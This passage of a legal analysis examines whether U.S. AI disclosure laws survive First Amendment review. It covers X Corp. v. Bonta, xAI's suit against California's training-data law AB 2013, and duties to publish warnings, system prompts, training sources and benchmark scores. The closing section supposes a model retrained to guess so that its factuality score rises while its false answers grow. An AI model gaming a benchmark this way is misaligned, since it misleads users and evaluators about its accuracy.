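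Judge William Shubb, who had blocked California's medical misinformation law eleven months earlier, refused to block this one in December 2023. He applied *Zauderer*, reasoning that companies only had to describe policies they already had.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel unanimously reversed the district judge. Judge Milan Smith accepted that a platform's terms of service might be commercial speech, but held that its opinions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics" were not. A company that tells the state whether posts about election fraud count as misinformation is taking a position. California replied that it wanted only transparency, and Smith asked, "transparency into what?" He pointed out that customers might also like to know the political affiliations of a platform's managers, but their interest would not make that information commercial.

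Strict scrutiny therefore applied, and California did not argue that the law could survive it. Smith suggested that a state might instead ask a company whether it moderates a category of speech, without asking it to define the category, or require a sample of removed posts, without asking why they were removed. He declined to say whether either rule would be constitutional. Goldman (2024) objects in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* that these are not real alternatives if courts might strike them down too.

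California then conceded that the disputed provisions violated the First Amendment. According to Technology Law's *X'ed Out*, a federal court permanently blocked them on 4 March 2025. Companies must still publish their terms of service, file them with the state and describe how they enforce them, including when a human reviews an automated system's actions.

An AI developer could use Smith's reasoning against a similar law. A state probably could not make the developer define misinformation and report how it trained its model to avoid each kind. This would probably be true even if the developer had already written the definitions down, because the Ninth Circuit did not think that putting an opinion in a company policy made it commercial speech.

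### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train a generative AI system. The summary must cover twelve topics, including who owns the datasets, roughly how large they are, when the developer collected them, whether they contain copyrighted or personal information, and how the developer cleaned them.

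xAI sued on 29 December 2025. It argued that the law compelled speech, destroyed the value of its trade secrets and was too vague. It also claimed that California was trying to influence its models' viewpoints indirectly, by exposing the data behind them.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's training-data disclosure law on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He thought the summaries the law requires were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. Someone with a medical question, for example, might want to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data. xAI had objected to a remark about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases", but the remark came from a labour federation that supported the bill. Bernal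 found nothing in the statute suggesting that California wanted to influence what models say.

Bernal was inclined to regard the summaries as factual and uncontroversial. He still applied *Central Hudson*, because the Supreme Court has rarely applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He found that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win. But he saw "a distinct possibility" that it would win eventually, since the evidence might show that such general summaries do little for consumers.

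The company, now called SpaceXAI, appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which does not appear to have ruled yet. The law remains in force, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are among the developers working to comply. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* says that SpaceXAI wants strict scrutiny, while California wants a more lenient test than Bernal used. A broad ruling for the company could endanger other disclosure laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require developers to publish their safety plans.

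The best guide to the appeal is the same court's ruling on climate reporting, issued on 9 November 2026. In Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez, a divided panel let California require large companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) reports that the majority treated these figures as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, without deciding whether *Zauderer* also applied. But the court found that California probably could not make companies report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or their own financial risks from climate change. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the judges objected that the risk reports required predictions and value-laden judgments on a politically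 contested subject.

A developer's list of the datasets it used is much like a company's record of its own emissions, so the climate ruling should help California against SpaceXAI. The ruling would not help a state that required developers to predict how much harm their models' errors will do. It is also preliminary, and further review is possible.

### Applying the tests to five possible duties

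| Duty | Likely test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Warn users that the model can be wrong | *Zauderer* | Survives if short and neutral |
| Publish the system prompt | *Central Hudson* | Probably survives if it covers the whole prompt |
| List training sources | *Central Hudson* | Probably survives |
| Publish a score on a named factuality benchmark | *Central Hudson*, or strict scrutiny if the test covers disputed questions | Uncertain |
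| State the model's ideological aims | Strict scrutiny | Almost certainly fails |

A duty to display the notice "This chatbot can give wrong answers" is the easiest to defend, because the notice is true of every model and the leading developers already display something similar. The Supreme Court also said in NIFLA that it was not questioning health and safety warnings long considered permissible. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's rule that shops must tell customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow.

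Warnings become harder to defend when experts dispute the risk. California tried to require cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate, although federal regulators thought it was unlikely to cause cancer. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit ruled against the requirement, partly because the state could spread its message in ways that burdened companies less. A notice that a chatbot "may spread vaccine misinformation" would be hard to defend for similar reasons. California's new mental health warnings for social media also face a lawsuit, according to *'No 1st Amend exception for CA'* (Bilyk, 2026).

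The wording and frequency of a warning also matter. A sentence at the bottom of the screen is almost no burden on a developer, but a paragraph before every answer might be as burdensome as the notice on the billboard. Developers might welcome a short warning, since OpenAI's warnings helped it defeat Mark Walters's defamation suit.

Requiring developers to publish their system prompts is more intrusive, because the prompts contain editorial instructions. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think such a requirement might survive a First Amendment challenge because the text already exists, so developers would not have to write anything new or take a side. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency about system prompts. Smith's opinion weakens this argument, because the provisions he blocked also covered policies that companies had already written.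 A rule would be safer if it required developers to publish the whole prompt, just as AB 587 still requires platforms to publish their terms of service. If it covered only the instructions about misinformation, the state would be choosing the controversial topic.

Developers could also claim that their prompts are trade secrets, although Anthropic and xAI have published theirs. Even a published prompt can give a misleading picture of a model, because it leaves out whatever the developer taught the model during training.

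A requirement to list training sources has a good chance of being upheld, for the reasons Bernal gave. AB 2013 is weakest where it requires developers to explain purpose, such as how a dataset furthers the system's intended use. SpaceXAI could argue that this forces it to disclose its reasons, which Smith distinguished from its policies. A state would go too far if it made developers rate each source for reliability or bias, because such a rating would be an opinion. Users might still learn more from the ratings than from AB 2013's disclosures, since "text from public websites" is true of almost every model.

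A requirement to state a model's ideological aims would almost certainly fail a First Amendment challenge. It would make a developer describe its own values on a contested subject, which is what courts objected to in the conflict minerals and climate risk cases. Exempting developers that have no such aims would not solve the problem, because AB 587 also required companies to report only the policies they had, and that did not save it. The FTC's proposed disclaimer has a similar problem.

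A legislature could combine several of these duties in a required model card, a short document that lists technical facts about a model, much as a nutrition label does for food. Many developers already publish model cards, though some contain very little. A court would probably judge each entry separately, so the legislature should make sure the rest of the card can survive if one entry fails. The trial court reviewing California's emissions law, for example, now has to decide whether the law's valid duties can stand without the duty to report suppliers' emissions.

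### A factual score on a disputed test

That Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions on AA-Omniscience correctly is a fact, but whether AA-Omniscience is the right measure of factual accuracy is a matter of opinion. A state that names one benchmark in a statute adopts the benchmark makers' choice of subjects, answer key and scoring rule, and requires every developer to publish the result as a measure of its own product.

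The objection is weakest when a test covers only settled facts and the law describes the score narrowly, as "the share of these 1,000 questions the model answered correctly". It is much stronger if the law calls the score a "truthfulness rating", which implies a general verdict on the model, or if the test includes disputed questions, such as the origin of COVID-19. A developer that disagreed with the answer key would then have to publish the state's criticism of its views.

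Developers can also cite research on benchmarks in their arguments. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks for construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. They found weaknesses in nearly every paper. Definitions of the quality being tested were often missing or disputed. Researchers frequently reused existing questions without checking that they represented the subject, and only about one in six papers used statistical tests to compare models.

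Suppose a model gets 160 of 200 questions right. Its score is 80%, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. A rival that scores 83% may be no more accurate, but a customer who sees only the two official scores would probably think it was.

*Central Hudson* requires a disclosure to advance the state's interest directly, and a badly designed factuality test might mislead the customers it is meant to inform. Bean and colleagues do not show that every such test is bad, and an imperfect test can still be useful. Still, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF conclude that mandatory benchmarks would probably raise First Amendment concerns today, though they think this could change as the tests improve. Until then, they would use benchmarks to check the claims that developers already choose to make.

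A state could also let each developer pick a test and require it to publish the method, the number of questions, the margin of error and the share of wrong answers. The state would then not have to choose an official benchmark. But every developer would pick a test on which its model scored well, and customers could not easily compare the results.

### Whether disclosure is a safe alternative

Supporters of disclosure laws see them as a way to help the public without controlling what models say. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which opposes government censorship, told the Ninth Circuit that governments need substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. It argues that the companies that build AI systems should not alone decide what the public learns about them. Sokhansanj and Arnold think such laws can survive court challenges if legislators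 require facts about the product and don't make companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue.

Goldman thinks that even the remaining parts of AB 587 are unconstitutional. To prove that a platform had described its moderation in too little detail, the state would have to examine the platform's editorial process. He expects companies to avoid that risk by publishing generalities, which would leave users no better informed. AEI also objects to extending a rule about the cost of hiring a lawyer to reports on what a platform considers misinformation.

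Goldman's concern is serious for any duty that officials can enforce only by second-guessing a developer's explanation. It is less serious for a benchmark score, which an inspector can check by rerunning the test, or for a published system prompt, which an inspector can compare with the one in use. A legislature could reduce the pressure on editorial choices by requiring only information that inspectors can check this way.

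### Whether reporting can make developers retrain

Even a purely factual report can change what a company does. In the climate case, the Ninth Circuit credited studies finding that emissions fell by about 7% to 8% when companies had to report them. It counted this in the law's favour, because California had a substantial interest in cutting emissions as well as in informing investors.

A state would be unwise to defend an AI disclosure law in the same way. Emissions are conduct, but if chatbot answers are protected speech, a state that requires a report in order to change them is trying to change speech. Bernal upheld AB 2013 for now partly because he saw no such attempt. In X Corp., the Ninth Circuit refused to consider whether officials meant to pressure platforms, but it did consider the pressure itself. It expected companies to face a public backlash however they moderated the listed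 categories, and even if they declined to define them.

Published instructions can expose AI developers to similar pressure. In July 2025, after Grok posted antisemitic remarks, readers found a line in its published system prompt telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted the line. The remarks would have caused an outcry anyway, but because the prompt was public, critics could complain about a specific instruction. xAI had published the prompt voluntarily, so deleting the line raised no First Amendment issue. If a statute had required xAI to publish only its politically sensitive instructions, the company could have argued that the state had invited the complaints.

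A required benchmark would probably affect training more than a published prompt would, because customers could rank developers by a single number. Suppose a state makes developers report the share of 1,000 questions their models answer correctly. One model answers 600 correctly and responds "I don't know" to the other 400, so it scores 60%. Its developer retrains it to guess, and a quarter of the 400 guesses are right. The score rises to 70%, but the model now gives 300 false answers instead of none. Requiring developers to report wrong answers alongside right ones would reveal the change, though customers would still have to decide whether 100 more right answers were worth 300 more false ones.
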